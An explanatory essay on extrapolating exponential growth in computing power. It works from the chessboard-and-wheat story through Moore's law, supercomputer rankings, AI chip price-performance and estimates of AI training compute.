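# Extrapolating the growth of computing power, and how people misjudge exponential growth

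## Doubling times and the story of the chessboard

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, increasing by more each year than the year before. Computing power has grown roughly this way for decades, and many forecasts about artificial intelligence extrapolate that growth, which means they extend the trend beyond the period measured. People usually describe such trends by their doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

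The standard illustration is a story about the invention of chess. A ruler likes the new game so much that he offers its inventor any reward. The inventor asks for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling with each square up to the sixty-fourth. The ruler thinks this is a very small reward and agrees, but his officials then discover that they cannot supply that much wheat.

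### Where the story comes from

The best-known early version of the story is in *The Obituaries of Eminent Men*, a thirteenth-century Arabic biographical dictionary by Ibn Khallikan. He tells it while correcting a belief, held by many people he had met, that chess was invented by as-Suli, a tenth-century courtier famous for playing it well. Ibn Khallikan credits an Indian named Sissah, who made the game for a king called Shihram. Nobody knows anything certain about either man. In Ibn Khallikan's version, the king reproaches Sissah for asking too little. The officials work out the sum and report that they have nowhere near enough wheat. The king doesn't believe them, so he summons them, and they tell him that all the wheat in the world would fall short. He makes them prove it by multiplication, then tells Sissah that the request was even cleverer than the game.

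Ibn Khallikan began this book in 1256, which is why many accounts give that year for the story, but he worked on it until 1274, according to Kurdish Academy's *Ibn Khallikan's Biographical Dictionary*. The problem is much older. David Singmaster, a historian of mathematical puzzles, listed the earliest cases he knew of in his *Chronology of Recreational Mathematics* (2004), which places the chessboard problem in al-Ya'qubi around 875 and in al-Mas'udi in 943. By about 1000, calculating the exact total was a familiar exercise among scholars writing in Arabic. Repeated multiplication is older still. Singmaster tentatively dates the first tablets with geometric progressions, from Nippur in Mesopotamia, to about 2300 BC, nearly three thousand years before his date for chess.

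The story's ending varies. *The Invention of Chess* (2018), a modern retelling based mostly on al-Ya'qubi's version, replaces the king with a queen, and the philosopher waives the reward once the queen understands the sum. In other versions the inventor becomes a high adviser, or the ruler has him killed. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he first gave in 1995, set the story in China and used rice instead of wheat. He gave two possible endings, in which either the emperor goes bankrupt or the inventor is beheaded, and said it was not yet clear which one computing would follow.

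### What the board adds up to

The first square holds one grain and the nth holds 2^(n−1), so the first n squares hold S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) grains in total. Doubling every term gives 2S = 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^n. Subtracting the first sum from the second cancels every term except 2^n and 1, which leaves S = 2^n − 1. The whole board therefore holds 2^64 − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. A reader can check this total by squaring 2 six times (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) and subtracting one.

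Each square therefore holds exactly one more grain than all the earlier squares together. The fourth square has 8 grains, and the first three have 7 between them.

We can convert a number of grains into harvests by assuming that a grain of wheat weighs 65 milligrams, the weight of the traditional English unit also called the grain. The US Department of Agriculture puts world wheat production in 2025/26 at about 842 million tonnes.

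| Square | Grains on that square | Wheat laid out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 17 grams |
| 16 | 32,768 | 4.3 kilograms |
| 24 | 8.4 million | 1.1 tonnes |
| 32 | 2.1 billion | 279 tonnes |
| 40 | 550 billion | 71,000 tonnes |
| 48 | 141 trillion | 18 million tonnes |
| 53 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 585 million tonnes |
| 54 | 9.0 × 10^15 | 1.2 billion tonnes |
| 64 | 9.2 × 10^18 | 1,200 billion tonnes |

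The year's harvest runs out partway through the fifty-fourth square. Ten more squares follow, and filling the whole board would take about 1,400 such harvests.

This result hardly depends on the inputs. If a grain weighed a third less, the wheat would run out on the fifty-fifth square. In an essay from *The Economist* that uses rice, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the king has laid out 500 million tonnes, a year's world production, by the fifty-fifth square. *The Invention of Chess* puts the total weight of grain on the board at 75 billion tons, which is too low by a factor of sixteen if a grain weighs 65 milligrams. Even an error of that size would delay the shortfall by only four squares, because doubling the harvest or halving the weight of a grain delays it by one square.

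Suppose the inventor had asked for 1.5 times as much grain on each square as on the one before, instead of twice as much. The whole board would then hold about 24,000 tonnes, which the ruler could have supplied. A modest mistake about the growth rate can therefore ruin a forecast of when an exponential will reach some ceiling, even though a large mistake about the height of the ceiling may change the forecast only slightly.

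Ibn Khallikan doubted the total until an accountant in Alexandria convinced him, using a method that is still a good way to get a feel for such numbers. The accountant doubled the grains up to the sixteenth square, found 32,768, and said from experience that this many filled a pint measure. He then doubled pints, and later bushels. By the fortieth square he had 174,762 bushels, which he treated as one full granary. Ten more doublings gave 1,024 granaries, more than any city could have, so he counted that as one city's worth. Fourteen more gave 16,384 cities on the last square alone. He said the world does not contain that many cities, and cited the circumference of the Earth as evidence. The translator checked the sums and found them exact, but thought the geographical argument inconclusive.

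The accountant's proof has two parts, which correspond to two morals of the story. The first is that the king badly underestimates the sum. Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias, and it was strong enough that Ibn Khallikan, a learned man who already had the answer, still doubted it. The second is that nobody ever delivers the full amount, because there isn't enough grain to go past the fifty-fourth square.

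Writers have tended to draw the lesson that suits them from the chessboard story. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources, used it to argue that exponential growth in a finite world soon stops. Kurzweil used it to convey how much computing power was on the way, but his figures support the argument about limits just as well. He estimated that the emperor's rice, at ten grains to the square inch, would need fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, including the oceans.

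### Why an exponential has no knee

Graphs of exponential growth often seem to have a bend, or "knee", where a long flat stretch turns into a steep climb. The knee comes from how the graph is drawn, so it isn't a stage that computing can reach.

On a graph of the first twenty squares, with ordinary axes scaled so that the twentieth reaches the top, the sixteenth stands at one sixteenth of the full height and most earlier squares are close to zero, so the growth appears to take off at around the seventeenth. A graph of the first forty squares looks the same, except that the take-off has moved to around the thirty-seventh and the seventeenth is now indistinguishable from zero. Because 2^(x+s) = 2^s × 2^x, moving s squares along the curve multiplies every height by the same constant, so every stretch of the curve is a vertically scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length.

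An exponential curve bends most sharply at the point where its slope equals 1/√2, but the position of that point depends on the units. Counting the wheat in sacks of 1,024 grains instead of single grains moves that point ten squares further along the board.

### The "second half of the chessboard"

Kurzweil nevertheless treated the middle of the board as a turning point. In his account, little happens in the first half. After thirty-two squares the emperor has given up about 4 billion grains, a field's worth of rice, and has begun to notice. The trouble comes in the second half. Kurzweil counted about thirty-two doublings in computer performance from the relay machines of the early 1940s to 1995, which put computing at the midpoint of the board, and he expected the more interesting changes to come next.

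The count is less exact than it sounds. Kurzweil gave a doubling time of eighteen months, but that would make about thirty-five doublings from 1942 to 1995. He placed the 1950s on squares six to eleven and the early 1980s on the twenty-fifth, which fits a doubling time closer to twenty months. He also described Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, as 1,500 times faster than its predecessor of 1940. That is more than ten doublings, yet he placed computing on only the sixth square in 1950. For computer memory he reported a 100-millionfold gain per unit cost since 1948, which is between twenty-six and twenty-seven doublings and well short of halfway across the board. Kurzweil (2000) told the story again in *The age of spiritual machines* and still counted about thirty-two doublings, although a doubling time of eighteen months would have added about three since the talk.

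The starting date matters even more. Kurzweil held that the eighteen-month doubling went back to the punched-card machines of the 1890 census. If the count starts in 1890, it reaches thirty-two doublings in 1938, before any of the machines he placed on the first square were built. It reaches the end of the board in 1984.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at MIT, used the same image in their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*. They started in 1958 and assumed a doubling every eighteen months, so their halfway mark falls in 2006, eleven years after Kurzweil's. With a doubling time of two years, it would have fallen in 2022. The date depends on the chosen starting year and doubling time, and thirty-two doublings is the halfway mark only because a chessboard has sixty-four squares, so reaching it has no special significance for computing.

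*The Economist*, summarising Brynjolfsson and McAfee, wrote that in the second half of the chessboard each new round brings a jolt as powerful as all the previous rounds combined. This is just as true in the first half, where the third square has 4 grains and the two before it have 3 in total. The essay made a better point about thresholds, which is that doubling a capacity changes little while it is too small to be useful, but a few more doublings can change a lot once it is useful. This can certainly happen, but the threshold depends on the task, not on the number of doublings since 1958, and has to be found separately for each task.

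A commentator in ThinkProgress' *The Back Half Of The Chessboard* drew a bolder conclusion, that the changes of the two decades after 2011 should dwarf those of the two decades before. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows by a factor of about 10,000 in each period. The proportional gain is the same, but the amount added in the second period is about 10,000 times larger. The conclusion therefore holds if the effects of computing depend on the absolute amount of computing power, but not if they depend on the number of doublings. The chessboard story doesn't show which is right, because that depends on what people do with the computing power.

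### Rates, units and scales

A doubling time and a yearly growth factor express the same rate. A quantity with a growth factor of g is multiplied by g each year, so it grows by a factor of g^T over T years. The doubling time is the T for which g^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln g years. For growth of 2.5× per year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916, or about 0.76 years.

| Growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Time for 32 doublings |
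|---|---|---|---|
| 5× per year | 5.2 months | 9.8 million times | 14 years |
| 2.5× per year | 9 months | 9,500 times | 24 years |
| 1.49× per year | 1.7 years | 54 times | 56 years |

Small differences in the growth rate lead to enormous differences in the result if the growth lasts. Growth of 5× a year produces twice as much as growth of 2.5× after one year, but 1,024 times as much after ten. Conversable Economist wrote of computing power doubling every "18 months or two years" for half a century, but over fifty years those two doubling times give results that differ by a factor of about 320.

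The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about five hours to perform one operation for each grain on the chessboard. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI model, so it depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. To add up chips of different kinds, analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, judged by peak specifications. Price-performance is the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

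The chessboard also illustrates the difference between a flow and a stock. The grains placed on a single square are a flow, and all the grains placed so far are a stock. In computing, the flow is new compute, the computing power of the AI chips sold in a given period. The stock is installed compute, the computing power of all the AI chips in existence at a given moment.

While growth is steady, annual sales and installed compute grow at the same rate. If sales grow by a factor g every year and no chip goes out of use, the latest year's sales make up (g − 1)/g of installed compute, which is a third at 1.49× per year, 60% at 2.5× and 80% at 5×. The growth rates diverge when sales growth slows. If sales have been doubling every year and then go flat, installed compute still grows by 50% in the first flat year and by a third in the second, so someone who tracks only installed compute will be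 late to notice that sales have stopped growing.

Ordinary graphs are nearly useless for showing exponential growth because the last few doublings flatten everything before them. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 million to 100 million. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A change in the growth rate appears as a bend, which stays at the same date when the units change. Kurzweil's evidence for a century of steady growth was a chart of this kind, on which he said calculators and computers since 1890 form an essentially straight line.

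A logarithmic scale makes large errors look small. On an axis that runs from one grain to the full chessboard, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only one sixty-fourth of the axis. A straight line on this scale also describes only past growth and doesn't show that the growth will continue. A logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, looks almost as straight in its early part.

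Anyone who extends a trend in computing power therefore has to work out how large the quantity gets if the rate holds, and whether the rate will hold. The first is arithmetic, though people often get it wrong. The second depends on whether there are enough resources to sustain the growth, as the doubling on the chessboard depends on the supply of grain.

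## Measured progress in computer hardware since 1965

The claim that computing power keeps doubling may refer to the number of transistors on a chip, its clock speed, the calculations a machine performs per second, or the calculations it performs per dollar or per kilowatt-hour. All of these rose quickly together from the early 1970s to the mid-2000s, so the distinction hardly mattered. Since then they have risen at very different rates, and clock speed has barely risen at all.

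### What Moore counted

The best-known doubling is Moore's law, which goes back to a magazine article by Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely, so beyond some point the cost per working component rises. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore found that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change much for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975.

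According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, so he extended the trend for about twice as long as he had observed it. His projections didn't quite follow a steady yearly doubling. He expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to reach about 1,000 by 1970, which is a doubling every fourteen months. Reaching 65,000 by 1975 would then take a doubling every ten months.

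Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He counted the components on the most complex chips on the market, which is slightly different from the number that minimizes the cost per component. This count had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mostly from wasting less of the chip on wiring and insulation between components. Moore thought that design could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the count every 1.7 years, which is close to the rate he predicted.

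This was a better way to extrapolate than extending the line again, because the graph of the total showed sixteen years of steady growth but didn't show that the largest of its three sources was nearly used up.

Many writers, including Kurzweil, give a doubling time of eighteen months, but neither of Moore's two papers contains that figure. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people had described Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies, given that Moore himself had halved the rate within a decade.

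### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974 by analyzing what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lowers the operating voltage by the same factor. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

1. The capacitance, which determines how much charge the transistor needs to switch at a given voltage, falls by a factor of k. So does the current.
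2. The switching time is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also falls by k, and the chip can run k times faster.
3. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³. With k times as many switches per second, each transistor uses 1/k² of the power it used before.
4. The same area now holds k² as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

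A generation of chips typically had a k of about 1.4, which gave twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, with no more heat to remove. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster at the same power per unit of area, though he didn't work out the scaling.

Chip designers could not keep lowering the operating voltage. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and to keep switching fast at a lower operating voltage it needs a lower threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold for each 0.1-volt reduction in the threshold. By the mid-2000s, leakage had become a large part of chips' power use, and operating voltages stopped falling at around one volt.

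With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k instead of k³. A new generation with k = 1.4 then produces 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area at the old clock speed, and twice as much if the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, so designers stopped raising the clock speed. The Next Platform (2019) dated the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007, and reported that processors rarely ran much above 3.5 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) and that the upper limit was about 5 gigahertz.

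Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Forecasts that extended this trend failed badly. It would have reached about 400 gigahertz by 2022, but Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from that year, runs at under 2 gigahertz. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 640 times as many as that Pentium 4, so the number per chip kept doubling about every two years. Part of that increase came from larger chips. The H100 is about seven times larger than the Pentium 4, and transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.8 years. The comparison is rough because the two chips do different jobs.

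Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put more processing units, or cores, on each chip. According to The Next Platform, going from 2 to 4 gigahertz reliably doubles a program's speed, but going from two cores to four usually gives a smaller gain, because most programs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. The end of Dennard scaling hurt AI far less than ordinary software, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of units can share that work.

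### Cost and energy over the long run

Transistor counts only go back to about 1960. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus covered a much longer period by comparing the cost of a standard set of calculations on machines of every era, starting with people who worked by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, or 41 to 46 doublings, depending on the standard of comparison. The ends of this range differ by a factor of 45, but this has little effect on the long-run growth rate because the period is so long.

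Nordhaus also found a major break around the Second World War, after which progress was far faster. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that calculators and computers since 1890 form an essentially straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both used data on similar machines, so the shape of the early trend seems to depend on which machines each author includes and how he rates mechanical calculators against electronic machines. The evidence for rapid growth since the 1940s is much stronger.

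In a 2011 paper, Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on energy use, and his colleagues estimated how many calculations computers performed per kilowatt-hour when running at full speed. They found that the number doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The trend held across vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two and a half years after 2000. The end of Dennard scaling explains this slowdown well. While the scaling lasted, each generation of chips cut the energy per switch by a factor of nearly three, and later generations cut it by much less. The long-term average hid the slowdown because the slow years were only a small part of the period.

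### The supercomputer list

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since June 1993 by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 1.17 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the first list to 1.21 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1.21 exaflop/s, in June 2018, according to slides from TOP500 (2018). By November 2026 the total was 19.57 exaflop/s (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*).

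The total speed of the machines on the TOP500 list and the speed of the slowest one have both grown at varying rates. The first two rows of the table use growth rates that TOP500 published in 2014, and the other rows use rates calculated from the speeds on the lists.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500th machine | 1994–2008 | 1.90× per year | 1.1 years |
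| 500th machine | 2009–2014 | 1.55× per year | 1.6 years |
| 500th machine | June 2018 – November 2026 | 1.18× per year | 4.2 years |
| All 500 together | June 1993 – June 2013 | 1.84× per year | 1.1 years |
| All 500 together | June 2013 – November 2026 | 1.40× per year | 2.1 years |

If the total had kept growing at its pre-2013 rate, it would have reached about 780 exaflop/s by November 2026, forty times the actual figure.

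Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. That alone doesn't explain why growth slowed in 2008 for the 500th machine but only in 2013 for the total. The Next Platform reported that Strohmaier attributed the gap to different buyers at the two ends of the list. Companies own most of the machines near the bottom, and they put off buying when new hardware offers too little for the money. Government laboratories own most of the machines at the top and have steady budgets, so for some years they could save up for longer and buy something bigger. The Next Platform added that many large systems also switched to graphics processors in those years, which gave them a one-time gain. The slower growth long outlasted the 2007 recession, which some people had blamed for it.

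Electricity probably contributed too. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) noted that the largest power draw on the list had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. A centre that reaches the limit of its power supply has to build a new facility or wait for more efficient hardware. The current leader, a Chinese machine called LineShine, draws 42 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It runs 13.8 million cores at 1.55 gigahertz, a clock speed that desktop computers had reached by 2001. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list performed 73.3 billion operations per second per watt, only slightly more than the 72.7 billion achieved by the most efficient machine two years earlier.

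Feldman also wrote that the total had been growing more slowly than Moore's law since about 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) found the same break in 2013 but concluded that growth since then fits Moore's law exactly. Much of this disagreement may be due to how Moore's law is defined. Growth of 1.40× per year is almost exactly a doubling every two years, but well below the 1.59× per year needed to double every eighteen months.

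Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020), in *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, compared No. 1 machines with a trend line that starts at the first No. 1 machine in 1993 and doubles every eighteen months. They found that every No. 1 machine from 1997 to 2018 was above the line. Because the line starts in 1993, early gains could keep later machines above it even after growth slowed. From June 2013 to June 2018, the top speed rose by a factor of 3.6, while doubling every eighteen months would have given a factor of ten.

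A short period can reveal little about the long-term trend, as the latest lists illustrate. The total rose by 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, with LineShine alone accounting for more than half of the increase. It then rose by only about 4% in the following half-year. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the November list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever. Growth over the full year was 31%, a little below the average since 2013.

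Some of the current weakness arises because AI data centres are taking much of the supply of new hardware. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the lack of new machines to this demand, and the list's organisers have made the same point. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* noted that the list only covers machines whose owners submit a result. The owners of large AI clusters mostly have no reason to submit one, so the TOP500 is a poor guide to the world's total computing power, although it remains a good record of scientific computing.

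The test also uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. AI models need far less precision, and chips can do less precise arithmetic much faster. TOP500 runs a second test that allows lower precision for most of the work, and LineShine falls from first place to fourth on it. A machine that SoftBank built from Nvidia's AI chips rises from 21st to seventh, because it runs 24 times faster on the second test than on the first. Chip designers have put much of their recent effort into low-precision arithmetic, which the main list doesn't measure.

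### What a dollar buys in AI chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) lists this as a doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. It then fitted a straight line to the twelve quarterly values on a logarithmic scale to get the growth rate.

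Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Most of the growth in the average came from this switch, as the price-performance of individual chips hardly changed. In Epoch's data, an H100 gave about 10% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2024, because its price had fallen and the dollar had lost value. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, gave 2.3 times as much as the H100.

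The result therefore depends heavily on the period. The same calculation on parts of Epoch's quarterly data gives very different rates.

| Quarters included | Growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% a year | 12 years |
| Early 2023 to end of 2024 | 19% a year | 4.0 years |
| Early 2023 to end of 2025 | 49% a year | 1.7 years |
| Early 2024 to end of 2025 | 83% a year | 1.1 years |

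Extending these trends for five years gives a factor of 2.4 from the second row and 20 from the last, although the two periods share a year of data. Even for the full period, comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. The average rose by only about 2.5% between the last two quarters of 2025, so growth may already have been levelling off, at least until the next generation of hardware arrives.

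Epoch's confidence interval measures how far the twelve points scatter around a line, assuming that a line is the right shape. It doesn't account for the possibility that growth stepped up once rather than following a faster trend, and twelve quarters with only one change of hardware generation are too few to distinguish the two.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate was much lower. In *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, Rahman (2024) estimated growth of about 30% a year, which doubles price-performance every 2.6 years. Over ten years, that rate multiplies price-performance by 14, while the newer estimate of 49% a year multiplies it by 54. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods. The earlier one used the release prices of leading data-centre chips plus a share of the cost of the server around them. The newer one leaves out the server and weights each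 chip by how much buyers spent on it.

A longer period doesn't settle which is right. Epoch calculates that the GB300 is 37 times more cost-effective than Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also comes to about 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 was Nvidia's last data-centre chip without special units for multiplying tables of numbers, and adding those units produced a large jump that Nvidia can't repeat. A comparison that started one generation later would leave out that jump.

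Profit margins also affect the figures. The price-performance of Google's TPU v6e is about two and a half times the average for all chips sold at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but includes Nvidia's profit in the prices of Nvidia's chips. If large companies designed more of their own chips, average price-performance would rise even without technical progress. For a forecast several years ahead, a range of 30% to 50% a year seems to reflect the uncertainty better than either estimate alone.

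### Why renting became more expensive

The price of renting AI chips rose by roughly 30% in 2026, and memory prices rose too. At the higher rental price, a customer renting the same type of chip got about 23% less computing per dollar.

Rental prices can rise even as chips improve. Epoch's series ends in 2025 and uses the prices that the first owners paid, whereas a rental price depends on current demand for time on existing chips. Normally a better chip lowers the rent on older ones, because customers can do the same work more cheaply on the new one. But when demand grows faster than factories can deliver, customers who can't get new chips bid up the rent on old ones.

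A memory shortage can make a finished server more expensive even while its processors improve. AI chips and the servers around them need a lot of memory, and manufacturers take years to build new memory factories. Epoch's measure would miss much of the price increase, because it leaves out the rest of the server and keeps a single price for almost every chip.

A forecast of how much computing power a budget will buy needs to account for shortages as well as technical progress. Suppose new chips deliver 49% more computing power per dollar at normal prices, but a shortage raises all prices by 30%. A fixed budget then buys only 15% more than the year before. Shortages usually end, so that 15% is a poor guide to growth over the next decade, but ignoring the shortage could easily make a two-year forecast badly wrong.

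### The research behind each doubling

All of these trends come from people working to improve chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the growth of this research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average income of male university graduates in the US, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This "effective number of researchers" rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

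Over the same period, the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years. Each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to a factor of 18 over about 21 doublings. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They treat the growth rate as constant, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

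The exact factor is uncertain. It was 25 in a draft abstract quoted by Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, but 18 in the final paper that Bloom and his co-authors published in the *American Economic Review*. The main difficulty is deciding which research to count. Intel, for example, works on much besides making transistors smaller, and semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in its early years to 8% by 2010. The factor for the whole industry ranges from 8 to 26, depending on how the authors adjust for this. For Intel alone it is 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

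Missing data from the early years could also exaggerate the increase, despite efforts to include the many firms that no longer exist. On the other hand, if Moore's law has slowed, as the figures for transistors per square millimetre suggest, research productivity has fallen even further than estimated. No plausible correction comes close to removing the increase.

The finding also gives a rough idea of what would happen if research spending stopped growing. Suppose, as the paper suggests, that the work needed for a doubling depends on how much progress engineers have already made. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the last. In twenty years there would be between six and seven doublings instead of ten, so the number of transistors would grow about a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. This estimate ignores any physical limit on how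 small transistors can get, so the slowdown would happen even without one. It would be very hard to see on a graph for the first few years, because the first doubling would be only a few months late.

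## Measured growth in the computing power used for AI

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in the computing power used for AI. Developers have also bought far more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI publishes most of the available measurements, and the main quantities it tracks grow at very different rates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
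| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× per year | 5.2 months |
| New compute | 2023 | about 6× per year | 4.6 months |
| New compute | since 2024 | 2.5× per year | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× per year | 7 months |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3× per year | 10 months |

All of these can be right at once, because they measure different things.

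### How analysts estimate training compute

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. Epoch keeps a database of these estimates, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains the database's rules. Each figure covers a model's initial training and any later fine-tuning. Epoch records the developer's figure if there is one, and otherwise mostly estimates it from the hardware used or from the size of the model and its training data.

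The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, and each chip's peak is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The training compute is then 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider may know only the number of chips. If the chips reached between 30% and 50% of their peak and the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, the estimate ranges from 1.5 × 10^26 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

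The other method uses the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The method works well when the developer publishes both numbers, but the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing them.

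Epoch's database counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore double the recorded training compute with the same chips and the same length of run. Some of the measured growth may come from such switches. Epoch's price-performance series adjusts for the number of bits, so it isn't strictly comparable with the training compute series.

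Epoch's trend of 5× per year follows the top five models by training compute, which has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Our World in Data has a longer and broader series that covers all "notable" models, such as those that set a new state of the art or had many users. It has grown more slowly, at about 4.3× per year since 2010. Over ten years, growth of 5× per year instead of 4.3× produces a 4.5 times larger increase in compute.

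Comparing single models gives a still lower rate. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 3,000 times the figure for GPT-3, or growth of 3.6× per year. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so starting from it understates the general trend. But if the record had grown 5× per year since GPT-3, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than eight times the highest estimate. For forecasting the single largest model, a rate near 4× looks safer than 5×.

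### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Part of this growth comes from larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, including any machine that had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it started operating. The performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5× per year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× per year. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, but the largest machines are probably the least likely to be missing.

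Dividing the 5× growth in training compute by these two factors leaves a factor of about 2. The table's last column gives each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, meaning its share of the doublings.

| Factor | Growth factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× per year | 29% |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× per year | 29% |
| Longer runs and everything else | 2.0× per year | 42% |

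Longer runs can't account for all of the last row. If they did, a one-month run in 2020 would have become a run of more than four years by 2026. The rest probably comes from developers using a larger share of each machine, getting closer to the chips' peak speed, spreading runs over several machines or switching to less precise arithmetic. If recent estimates of training compute are too high, the last row is too high as well.

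The same growth can also be split into higher spending and more compute per dollar. Epoch estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5× per year. For training compute to grow 5× per year, the compute each dollar buys must grow 1.43× per year, which is close to the 1.49× that Epoch found for chips alone. Spending therefore accounts for 78% of the doublings and better value for 22%. Longer runs count as spending because a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays roughly twice as much. The share for better chips is lower than in the table because faster chips also cost more.

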